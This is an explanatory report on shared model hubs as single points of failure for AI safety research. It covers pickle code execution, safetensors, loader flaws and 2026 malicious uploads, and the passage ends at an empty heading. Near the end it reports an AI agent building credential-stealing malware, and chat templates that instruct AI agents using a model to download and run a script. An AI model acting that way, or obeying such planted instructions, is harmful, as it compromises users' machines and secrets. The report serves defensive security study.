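# Shared model hubs and dataset hosts as concentrated points of failure for AI safety

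## What do AI safety researchers keep on model hubs, and how few hubs are there?

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish, find and download trained AI models. The same site is often also a dataset host, which stores and shares the collections of text, images or test questions that people use to train and check those models. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, owned by a US company of the same name. GitHub, Kaggle, ModelScope and Ollama offer some of the same services.

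AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, rely on these sites for much of the models and data they use. They download the weights of the models they study (the numbers a model learns in training), test sets, data for training safer models, and classifiers that separate harmful text or images from harmless ones. They also upload their own work. Sharing this way is cheap and convenient, and it makes research easier to repeat, but a problem at one company's website can affect a large part of the field at once.

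*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, up to December 2024. Half of them, 72, were only on GitHub, the site where most programmers share code. Another 55 were on both GitHub and Hugging Face, and 17 were only on Hugging Face. The review included only datasets that people could download from at least one of these two sites, so the count excludes safety data kept elsewhere. The reviewers noticed a shift towards Hugging Face among recent datasets.

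*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a later catalogue, lists 195 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It reports stale GitHub repositories for 137 of them and stale Hugging Face datasets for 96, so at least 96 keep data on Hugging Face. An owner who stopped looking at a dataset two years ago is unlikely to notice if somebody else changes it, though staleness is not a fault in itself, since a test set should not change.

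### How a hub works

A hub keeps each project in a repository, a folder that holds the project's files and their full history. A repository's name consists of a namespace, which is the account it belongs to, followed by the project's name. For example, SimulaMet/simpleaudit-scenario-packs is a set of test scenarios under the account of SimulaMet, a Norwegian research centre. Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, the version-control system that programmers use for code. Whenever the owner saves a change, Git records the exact state of all the files as a new revision. It labels the revision with a hash, a long string computed from the contents, so different contents give a different hash.

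Programs do most of the downloading. A researcher's script names a repository, and a library (a package of ready-made code) fetches the files. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* describes a command that needs only the repository's name to fetch everything in it. The script can also request one exact revision instead of the latest, which is called pinning, but it doesn't have to. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, documents a typical download function that accepts a hash but, without one, takes the latest state of the main branch, the repository's default line of development. Meridian Labs' *Datasets*, a guide to running evaluation tasks from Harbor, a registry separate from Hugging Face, also gives "latest" as the default and shows how to pin a task by its hash.

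After the first download, the library keeps a copy on the local disk. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes this cache, which has one folder for each revision and a record of which revision a name like "main" pointed to when the library last checked. A laboratory that has cached the files it needs can keep working for a while if the hub disappears.

Some repositories are gated, which means that only users who accept terms or get the owner's approval can download the files. To read a gated repository, or to upload files to a hub, a program needs an access token, a secret string that lets it act as a given user. NVIDIA's documentation for its evaluation software lists several gated test sets, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Aegis v2, which the software requires for its safety tasks. For another of its evaluation tools, NVIDIA tells users to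 store a Hugging Face token before they start, because most of the benchmarks need it. A machine that runs safety tests therefore often holds a working token for someone's Hugging Face account. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a tool that, after a login, can create repositories and upload files as well as download them. What someone could do with a stolen token depends on the permissions its owner gave it.

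Government evaluators work the same way. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes Inspect, a widely used framework for testing models. Its function for loading Hugging Face datasets reads each dataset from the hub once, caches it, and by default retries after a pause if the hub is unreachable. Inspect Evals, a companion collection of tests, includes a test that finds every Hugging Face dataset the collection uses and checks that it still exists and is valid.

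### What one safety study fetched

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) show these dependencies clearly in *When No Benchmark Exists* because they list nearly everything they used. In the problem they address, a Norwegian public agency must choose between language models, but nobody has written a Norwegian-language safety benchmark for public services. The agency can still compare the models with SimpleAudit, a tool from the same team.

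SimpleAudit uses two models to test a third. Each conversation starts from a scenario in a fixed pack. One model, the auditor, plays the user and probes for bad behaviour, and the target, which is the model being tested, answers over several turns. The remaining model, the judge, reads the transcript and gives a severity *s* from 0 (the worst failure) to 4 (no problem). For a pack of *N* scenarios, the score is 100/(4*N*) times the sum of the severities, so it runs from 0 to 100 and higher is safer.

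The researchers had no correct answers to check the score against, so they tested whether it measures safety by comparing ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, from which a third party had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. A useful score should be higher for the ordinary models. To repeat the whole study, a reader would need the following.

| What | Where it comes from | How the paper identifies it |
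|---|---|---|
| Four standard Qwen3.5 models, from 4 to 122 billion parameters | Unsloth's account on Hugging Face | Model name and level of compression |
| Three Qwen3.5 models with refusals removed | HauhauCS's account on Hugging Face | Model name and level of compression |
| GPT-5, as a reference auditor and judge | OpenAI's servers | Dated version |
| The scenario packs | The researchers' own Hugging Face dataset, and the released code package | Pack version, stored with every run |
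| SimpleAudit's benchmarking branch, the rival tool Petri, and llama.cpp, which runs models locally | GitHub | Commit hash |
| Eight more Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 versions, for a comparison across languages | Not stated | Model name and numerical precision |
| Borealis and Gemma 3 in four sizes each, for the Norwegian case | Not stated | Model name and size |

The paper pins these three pieces of software to exact revisions and gives no revision hash for any model file. That is common practice and no special failing of this team, who are more careful than most. (GitHub is not a fixed point either: the Petri repository moved to a new address while the researchers were writing.)

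The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, but the researchers downloaded copies that Unsloth had converted to GGUF, the format most people use to run models on personal computers. A GGUF file contains the weights, the settings and a chat template, a small script that arranges each conversation before the model reads it. The altered copies came from a separate uploader, HauhauCS. In the central comparison, at least three parties therefore stand between the original training run and the published number, and two of them are accounts on the same hub.

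Gautam and colleagues measure separation as the probability that a random run of the ordinary model scores above a random run of its altered twin, so 0.5 would be chance. With the largest Qwen model as both auditor and judge, and ten runs of each model, they report separations of 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three target sizes. Separation never fell below 0.89 across all the judge and auditor pairs they considered reliable.

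The paper's interpretation of that result depends on the assumption that the two models in each pair are equally capable and differ only in refusal. If HauhauCS had changed something else too, the scores would separate just as well but mean something different. There is no sign that this happened, but the main support for the assumption is an uploader's label.

The judge and auditor files also matter. In the paper's analysis of what makes scores vary, the target has an effect size of 0.52, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25 (partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside). These figures describe honest swaps of one model for another, not tampering, but they give an idea of how far a score can move when the auditor or judge changes and the target stays the same. The researchers argue that a change of judge mostly cancels out when two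 targets face the same judge, but a change of auditor does not.

SimpleAudit stores every transcript and verdict, and the team put these records on GitHub, so anyone can recompute the published tables without running a model. That would still be possible if HauhauCS deleted its account, but rerunning the experiment would be harder.

### How few hubs, and how lopsided

NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), reports that the platform has more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies are on it. About a year earlier, it had roughly 1.9 million models.

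The other sites are hard to rank against it by size because they count different things. GitHub is a code host that also holds a lot of data, including most of the safety datasets in the 2024 review. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, offers models and online notebooks for running them. ModelScope is Alibaba's hub and serves mainly Chinese users. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer, and it has a library of ready-packaged models.

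*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) studies five widely used hubs: Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub. These are at most four separate hosts, because TensorFlow Hub moved into Kaggle in 2023. PyTorch Hub is a way of loading models stored on GitHub. In practice, open safety research probably relies on two hosts, with weights and a growing part of the data on Hugging Face, and code and much of the older data on GitHub. For example, *Who Judges the Judges?*, a Chinese safety benchmark from September 2026, has 37,660 evaluated records on Hugging Face, while the scripts that check the records and run seven judge models over them are on GitHub.

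Use within Hugging Face is very uneven. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) draws on the company's internal weekly download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the paper's nine authors work for Hugging Face, which explains the access and is worth remembering when reading its findings.

The analysis included at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

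Only 2,875 different models ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week over a 265-week period. They make up about one in 650 of the models on the hub but account for 49.6% of downloads. The 2,875 models with the most total downloads would have at least as large a share, so the true concentration may be slightly higher.

Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for between 40% and 60% of cumulative Hugging Face downloads before late 2022. Since then, unaffiliated users, online communities and Chinese companies have taken much of that share, though concentration began to rise again in 2025. Longpre and colleagues also describe a new layer of intermediaries, accounts that compress or repackage other people's models. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, account for over 22% of recent downloads. Unsloth fills the same role in the SimpleAudit study. All of these downloads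 still came through Hugging Face, so the spread among uploaders does not reduce the dependence on a single hub.

Models also depend on one another. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used public records to link 1.86 million models to their parents, the existing models that people trained further, compressed or merged to make them. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, and some lines run to nearly 40 generations. For further training (fine-tuning) alone, they counted 191,072 parent-child links and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings. Each pair involves two models, so the average fine-tuned model has roughly 1,250 siblings. A few very large families raise that average, and a defect in one popular parent could pass to thousands of children. The records understate these ties because the study includes only the parents that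 uploaders declared. A parent's documentation is also, on average, about twice as long as its child's.

Laufer and colleagues found that the most downloaded model on the hub was a safety tool, a classifier from Falconsai that detects explicit images. Longpre's team put an image-editing aid and BERT, a language model from 2018, at the top of its all-time ranking. Laufer and colleagues used the hub's public download figure, while Longpre's team used cleaned internal logs and counted only downloads from a model's first year. A model's rank can therefore depend on how downloads are counted.

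A download count cannot show whether anyone used the file. Longpre's team give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, which downloads one small old model every time its developers' automatic tests run. Counts can also understate use, because a laboratory may download a test set once, cache it and run it a thousand times, and because they omit copies that people share by other routes. They don't measure importance either, since a test set with 300 downloads may decide whether a company releases a model. Both studies count models, so neither measures how concentrated the use of safety datasets is.

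### Three ways to fail, and two places

Security engineers group the ways a host can fail its users into three types. Integrity fails when somebody alters the files. Confidentiality fails when secrets get out. Availability fails when users cannot reach the files because of an outage, a deletion or a closed account.

A changed judge file in the SimpleAudit study would be a worrying failure of integrity because the run would still finish normally and print a score. *Who Judges the Judges?* offers some protection with a script on GitHub that checks the data against a list of file hashes. But the list is stored next to the data on Hugging Face, so an intruder who could rewrite the data could probably rewrite the list too, and the script would miss the change unless users had kept their own copy of the list. The check is better at catching a damaged download.

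Confidentiality covers access tokens, private repositories and gated test sets. A leaked test set loses much of its value because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A leaked token can be worse, because a thief can use it to alter files if it grants write access. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Availability failures are at least easy to notice. Inspect's retries will get a researcher through a short outage, and a cached copy of the file will get them through a longer one. If the owner deletes the file, neither helps a newcomer who has no cached copy.

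A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. Whether Hugging Face is one depends on whether the files a user needs are also available elsewhere. The 2024 review found 55 datasets on both Hugging Face and GitHub, so users of those datasets can turn to GitHub, provided the two copies match. The SimpleAudit paper lists one source for its altered Qwen models. Splitting a project between hosts does not give the same protection as copying it, since a benchmark with its data on one site and its code on the other needs both sites to be working.

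Shared software can also be a single point of failure, and is easier to overlook. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists the programs that depend on its Python download library, huggingface_hub. They include vLLM, transformers (which loads language models), and datasets (which loads test and training data). A bad release of that library could affect all of them, even if no file on the hub had changed.

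Researchers also rely on shared programs to open model files after download. Digregorio and colleagues examined loading tools advertised as secure and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious model file run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Keeping copies on several hosts does not remove these flaws, because a laboratory could still open every copy with the same vulnerable program.

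## How can opening a model file run someone else's code?

To load a model, a program has to turn the bytes in a file back into objects in memory, such as tables of numbers and the layers that use them. This step is called deserialization. Some formats store only numbers and labels, which the program copies into place. Others store instructions for rebuilding the objects, which the program carries out. Whoever wrote the file chose those instructions, so opening it can run code that person wrote.

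### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. Most AI research software uses Python, and PyTorch, the main library for building models, has long saved weights in pickle files. The official Python documentation page, *pickle*, begins with a warning that the format is not secure and that users should open only data they trust.

The danger comes from the design. A comment in Python's source code, of which Android keeps a copy, defines a pickle as a program for a virtual machine, a simple computer that exists only in software. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe how this machine works. It reads instructions in order and keeps its results on a stack, a pile in which each new item goes on top. The instructions do five kinds of work:

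1. Some create a simple value, such as a number, a piece of text or an empty list, and put it on the stack.
2. Some give the name of a function, or of a class (the definition of a kind of object). Python finds it among the installed software, imports it and puts it on the stack.
3. Some take a function and its inputs from the stack, run the function, and put the result on the stack.
4. Some fill in the details of an object that is already there, such as the weights of a layer.
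5. The last one stops the machine, and the program that opened the file receives the top item as the finished object.

The calls in step 3 have a legitimate purpose. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a small library with an object that represents a table of weights. When the library saves this object, the pickle file records the name of the library's function for reading weights and the name of the file that holds them. To load the object, Python imports the function, calls it with the name of the weights file and gets the table back.

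The format doesn't restrict which functions a file can call. By default, Python imports any class or function that the file names. The file contains only the names of functions, not their code, but this is little protection because every Python installation includes functions that can run other programs.

The calls happen during loading, before the user has asked the model anything. The file can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing. The calls run with the user's permissions, which on a machine that runs safety tests often include reading a Hugging Face token.

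Python's documentation suggests signing pickle files so that recipients can check whether anyone has altered them. This helps colleagues who share a key, but it doesn't protect someone who downloads a stranger's model, because the stranger could sign a malicious file. The documentation also suggests JSON, a plain text data format, as a safer choice for untrusted files. JSON can represent only a few basic types of data, and reading it does not in itself run any code.

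### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the company needed a way to share model weights without letting the files execute code. In April 2026 it handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

Docs.rs' *safetensors 0.6.2*, the documentation for the software library that reads and writes the safetensors format, describes a file with three parts. The first eight bytes store the length of the header. The header, written in JSON, lists every tensor (a table of numbers with any number of dimensions) with its name, number type, shape, and the positions where its values begin and end. The rest of the file contains the values.

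Docs.rs gives the example of a 1 × 16 × 256 tensor of 16-bit numbers. It has 4,096 values of two bytes each, so its start and end positions should be 8,192 bytes apart. The loader reads the header, goes to the start position and reads the next 8,192 bytes as numbers. The header has no field for a function name, and the loader has no instruction for calling a function. If an attacker wrote program code into the values, the loader would read the code as a strange set of weights.

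The loader can still have faults. A header with an enormous stated size could exhaust a computer's memory, so the library refuses any header over 100 MB, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the library. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists ten findings, including that the header rules were loose enough for two programs to interpret the same file differently, and that the library did not check the weights for exceptional values such as infinity. The report also reviews the fixes, so the list describes the library as it was in 2023.

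One tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code, because a pickle file has to be opened before it can be converted. A safetensors copy protects the people who download it, but whoever makes the copy from an untrusted file takes the original risk unless they use a restricted loader.

Safetensors also doesn't check whether the weights are the right ones, so a file with a backdoor in its weights can still be valid. The format stores only tensors. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) point out in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that it cannot hold the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or the state of an unfinished training run. Software must get the architecture from somewhere else, and a repository has other ways to supply it.

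### How common the unsafe formats are

Casey and colleagues found 22,834 model files in the 4,023 most downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024. Of these, 9,368 were safetensors files, and the researchers classed the other 13,466 (59% of the total) as unsafe.

That share is probably too high. It includes 2,357 files from NumPy, a library for numerical work, and 1,919 in ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) rated 15 formats for exposure to code injection and judged both of these not vulnerable. Casey and colleagues did run code from ONNX files, but their method works only if the victim takes an extra step to execute it. Without the NumPy and ONNX files, the unsafe share falls to about 40%. Nearly all the remaining unsafe files use some form of pickle.

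More recently, Kellas and colleagues tracked repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points from January 2023 to March 2025. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained a pickle file. Repositories with models only in pickle format had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Over 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

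Repositories that offer both pickle and safetensors had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads. Many people who download from them never open the pickle copy because their software loads the safetensors one. The 2.1 billion total is therefore a poor measure of how often people load these models from pickle. It is also far from a count of dangerous events, because almost all pickle files are harmless, though people have uploaded malicious ones.

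Large language models are less exposed to this risk than the average model. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out in safetensors. But Kellas and colleagues found that people who fine-tuned these models often uploaded an extra pickle file containing their training settings. This matters for safety research, which uses many fine-tuned models.

Digregorio and colleagues examined the 13 ways of saving and loading models that five popular libraries recommend. They classified 6 of these as allowing arbitrary code to run by design, and each library recommends at least one of the 6. They also cite scans by the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had covered 4.47 million model versions and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious. These flags are warnings, and scanners both raise false alarms and miss real threats.

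### Allowing only the calls a model needs

Since pickle is not going away soon, the alternative is to open pickle files more carefully. A program can refuse to import any function that is not on an approved list, called an allowlist. Python's documentation shows how to do this and warns programmers to be careful about what they approve.

PyTorch calls its version weights-only loading. It accepts tensors, basic data types and a small set of PyTorch's own functions, and it stops with an error if a file names anything else. Kellas and colleagues report that PyTorch introduced this mode in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. According to PyTorch, the latest release is version 2.15, from October 2026. A script can also request weights-only loading explicitly, so that it doesn't depend on the installed version's default.

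Some legitimate files use functions that are not on the list of allowed functions, so weights-only loading rejects them. Kellas and colleagues inspected 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them, or 15.4%, had at least one file that weights-only loading would reject. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month. The missing functions often came from reputable libraries such as NumPy.

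Developers tend to switch off safe defaults that break popular models. Flair, a text-analysis library, did this because its own models would not load otherwise. People who use Flair in the normal way therefore get unrestricted pickle loading, whatever PyTorch's default is, and they probably don't know it.

Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, makes a separate allowlist for each library. A Flair model, for example, should need only the functions that Flair uses to build its models, which anyone can identify from Flair's public source code. PickleBall starts from the class that defines the model. If the class has its own function for rebuilding objects, PickleBall approves that function and then examines the types of its inputs. If not, PickleBall approves the class and examines its variants and the types of all its parts. It repeats this for every new class it finds.

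The result is two lists, one of things that a file may import and one of things that it may call. For the 16 libraries in the study, the import lists had between 767 and 1,816 entries and the call lists had between 61 and 64. Many objects need to be imported but never called, so keeping the lists separate leaves an attacker with fewer things to call.

PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces the lists. If a file refers to something unapproved, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This allows models to load even when they contain unneeded leftovers from training, as a dozen Flair models did in the tests.

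The tests used 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones.

| Method | Harmless models loaded (of 252) | Malicious models blocked (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |

All of PickleBall's improvement over weights-only loading comes from four libraries: Flair, PyAnnote (for speech) and two versions of YOLO (for recognising objects in images). Weights-only loading rejected all 95 models from these libraries, while PickleBall loaded 46, just under half. PickleBall also failed to load two models from a text-to-speech library that weights-only loading had accepted.

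Weights-only loading did much worse here than in the survey of 1,426 repositories, because the researchers chose libraries that define their own kinds of model. Those are the hard cases where a tool like PickleBall would be useful.

The perfect score against malicious files deserves some caution. Existing scanners had already found 82 of the 84, and all of them used functions that no model library needs. The researchers built the other two to get past scanners. None of the 84 came from an attacker trying to beat an allowlist. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might combine approved functions to do harm. They knew of no such attack but had not ruled it out.

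Speed is not much of an obstacle to using PickleBall. It took a median of 14 seconds to make the lists for a library, which is necessary only when the library changes. It added under 3% to loading time on average. For some libraries, the researchers first had to adjust the source code by hand, and this step would need to be automated before most people could use the tool.

### Instructions outside the weights

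A repository that stores its weights only as safetensors can still lead a user's computer to run code. The weights can't be used without an architecture, and the most flexible way to supply one is as a program.

**Remote code.** Hugging Face's Transformers library has built-in code for well-known architectures. Someone who invents a new one can put Python files in the model's repository, and Transformers can download and run them if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. Hugging Face advises turning it on only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code they have read, according to a summary by the security company Penligent. A researcher who wants to try a new model on its release day may have to turn the setting on or wait for built-in support.

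Other tools have had weaker safeguards. PyTorch Hub routinely runs a repository's loading code, and Digregorio and colleagues found no scanning or integrity checks there. Datasets can carry code as well. At the time of Zhao and colleagues' 2024 study, Hugging Face's function for loading datasets by default ran any loading script included with a dataset. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face also exploited software that processes datasets.

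A model's configuration is a small JSON file that gives facts such as the type of model and the number of layers. Transformers reads this file every time it loads a model, and no setting turns this off, because the library needs the file to build the model. Safety depends on the library accepting only the facts it expects and ignoring everything else.

Keras, another library for building models, shows how hard this is. Its current format describes the whole model in JSON, and a setting called safe_mode, on by default, is supposed to block dangerous content. But the JSON names pieces of code for Keras to assemble, so reading it comes close to doing what pickle does. Three of the six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found were in Keras. The developers fixed one by limiting what a file could name, then tightened the limits after the researchers got around them. The researchers also found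 that Keras silently ignored safe_mode for models in an older format, which Keras 3.11.3 corrected.

During these exchanges, Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe_mode as a security boundary. It added, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." The Keras developers kept fixing the setting anyway. Both positions are reasonable, because safe_mode still stops some attacks and is useful as long as nobody relies on it to stop them all.

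People do seem to make that mistake. Digregorio and colleagues showed short scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models and asked how comfortable they would feel running them, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 4.5 with safe_mode off and 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried about unwanted code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only setting gives stronger protection, but it raised comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0. The names may be part of the reason, since "safe mode" sounds safer than "weights only", which sounds like a technical detail. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through social media.

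The **chat template** in a GGUF file turns a conversation, which is a list of messages, into a single text that a language model reads. It goes through the messages in order, puts a marker before each to show who wrote it, and may add standing instructions or a list of tools the model can use. Different models learned different markers in training, so each needs its own template.

Developers write these templates in Jinja, a small language for filling in web pages, with variables, conditions and loops. The user's software runs the template each time it prepares a conversation for the model. There is usually no setting like trust_remote_code for this, so protection depends on the software that runs the template. Transformers uses a sandbox, a restricted version of Jinja that blocks access to dangerous parts of Python. llama.cpp, which Gautam and colleagues used for their SimpleAudit study,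 is written in C++ and interprets templates itself, so templates cannot reach Python through it. Users can also replace the stored template with their own.

Zhao and colleagues rated GGUF as not vulnerable to code injection, and Kellas and colleagues knew of no dangerous operations in it. Both judgements are about attacks on the user's computer. A template can stay inside its sandbox and still change what the model reads, which could change the result of a safety test.

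### Four flaws in 2026

In 2026 security researchers disclosed several flaws that let a model repository run code even when trust_remote_code was off. One was in Transformers and three were in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images.

The security company Pluto found the Transformers flaw, which has the public identifier CVE-2026-4372. The library accepted internal settings in a model's configuration file when it should have ignored them, so a malicious file could make it fetch and run code from another repository without warning the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical and lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public database of flaws, gives upgrading to 5.3.0 or later as the remedy.

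Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, adds that the flaw worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels, which is common on machines with graphics processors. Vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads before the fix. The number of exposed machines must be far smaller, because many machines lacked the package and automatic downloads inflate the count. But a laboratory that runs its own models on graphics processors is the typical user of the package.

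Zafran, another security company, found the Diffusers flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that they shared a cause: Diffusers checked for permission to run a repository's code at one point and loaded the code at another. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains that the check was part of the download step, so any way of loading a model that skipped or shortened that step skipped the check too.

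| Flaw | Severity | What was affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Critical | Transformers, with the optional kernels package | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 out of 10 | Diffusers, loading models from the hub | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 out of 10 | Diffusers, on the first download of a model | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 out of 10 | Diffusers, in three variants, including models loaded from a local copy | 0.38.0 |

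One of these variants affected local copies, which are a common precaution. A local copy protects a laboratory from later changes on the hub, but it does not make the model's code safe to run. In this variant, using a local copy also removed a check that would otherwise have applied.

Hugging Face released the fixed version of Diffusers on 1 May 2026, and Zafran published its full account on 27 July, so users had nearly three months to update before that account appeared. The fix moved the check to the point where the library loads the code, so every route must pass through it. GCVE's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), a copy of the official notice for CVE-2026-44513, describes some partial measures but lists upgrading as the only complete fix. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, and Hugging Face's security team acknowledged it.

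A fix protects only the people who install it. Digregorio and colleagues found that after a Keras release with critical security fixes, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most of the newer ones. They suggest that people keep old versions partly so that earlier results stay reproducible. Safety researchers have this problem too, because the careful way to repeat a study is to install exactly the software that the original team used. If that includes a version of Transformers before 5.3.0, they also install the flaw.

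Underhill advises opening untrusted models on an isolated machine, keeping long-lived passwords and tokens off it, and limiting its network connections. Researchers can run an old experiment there with its old software, and malicious code in a model file would have little to steal.

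## What malicious uploads have been found, and how well do scanners catch them?

In 2024 the security company JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that could run unwanted code on a user's computer. About 95% were PyTorch models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, and around 20% opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the machine. Many seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so they may have been tests by security researchers.

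ReversingLabs, another security company, found two more malicious uploads in early 2025. Both gave an outsider access to the user's computer, and Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses to check pickle files, had not flagged them. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'*, ReversingLabs engineer Karlo Zanki describes them as closer to a trial of a new method than an active attack. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face quickly removed them.

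### The cases of 2026

The uploads of 2026 are harder to explain as tests. On 27 March somebody published a fake copy of the language model Qwen2. A real model of that kind needs about 300 MB of weights, but this copy's main file was 10 KB and contained only an instruction to open a reverse shell. The researcher Hala Ali found it three days later, after 108 downloads. Ali's advisory, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), records that every scanner on the site showed "No issue" or "Queued". Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the report.

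In May, an imitation of an OpenAI safety tool reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. OpenAI had released the real tool, Privacy Filter, in April to find and remove personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An unrelated account published the imitation with almost the same description but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems, it failed without any message.

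The security company HiddenLayer found the fake repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face had removed it by the next day. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-made patterns. A related account had uploaded six other repositories with nearly the same script on 24 April, so the operation had been going for about two weeks.

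Pluto Security, which also found the 2026 flaw in Transformers, uncovered a longer campaign in the autumn. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto counted 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The repositories posed as small Qwen2 models of the kind people use to test a server. If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, they installed a cryptominer, which uses the machine to earn cryptocurrency for someone else. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

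The most popular of these repositories contained no model. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of just over 32,000 for the whole campaign, and Hugging Face's automatic checks had not flagged it. The campaign began in September and Hugging Face had blocked this repository by 31 October, so it was online for two months at most. Hugging Face and ModelScope took down the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

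On 24 November JFrog reported a campaign that an AI agent seems to have run. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a fake Llama model that would steal passwords and keys from any machine that loaded it with the wrong settings, then post them to a Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, which published its own keys. JFrog used the leaked data to identify the agent as ARTEX, a hacking tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

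Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second malicious model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. (Only two of the 13 were finished malicious models. Nine were tests, and two were places to put stolen data.)

Three days after JFrog's report, the security project Malspark published *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), which describes the widest search so far, a scan of every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November. Five of the repositories were malicious, and they came from two accounts.

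One account uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November with a remote-control program for Windows hidden in each file. The chat templates were harmless until 26 November, when the uploader changed them so that the model would start each answer with a command that launched the hidden program if the user ran it. The other account offered three identical models. When a common phrase appeared in the conversation, their template directed any AI agent using the model to download and run a script.

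One of the five models accounted for 1,488 of the 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Antivirus and pickle scanners had not flagged the files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November, but that Ollama still offered a copy of one, which had been downloaded 173 times.

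All five repositories advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, including a supposed abliterated Qwen3.5. Gautam and colleagues needed such models for their SimpleAudit study. Safety researchers have good reasons to download models that don't refuse requests, and they often have to get them from strangers.

People also abuse Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages for hosting small apps. On 1 December JFrog reported 3,501 Spaces that advertised fake cheats for computer games and led visitors towards malware. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) notes that this figure counts pages, not infected machines. A researcher who only downloads models would never encounter these pages.

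### How rare are malicious models?

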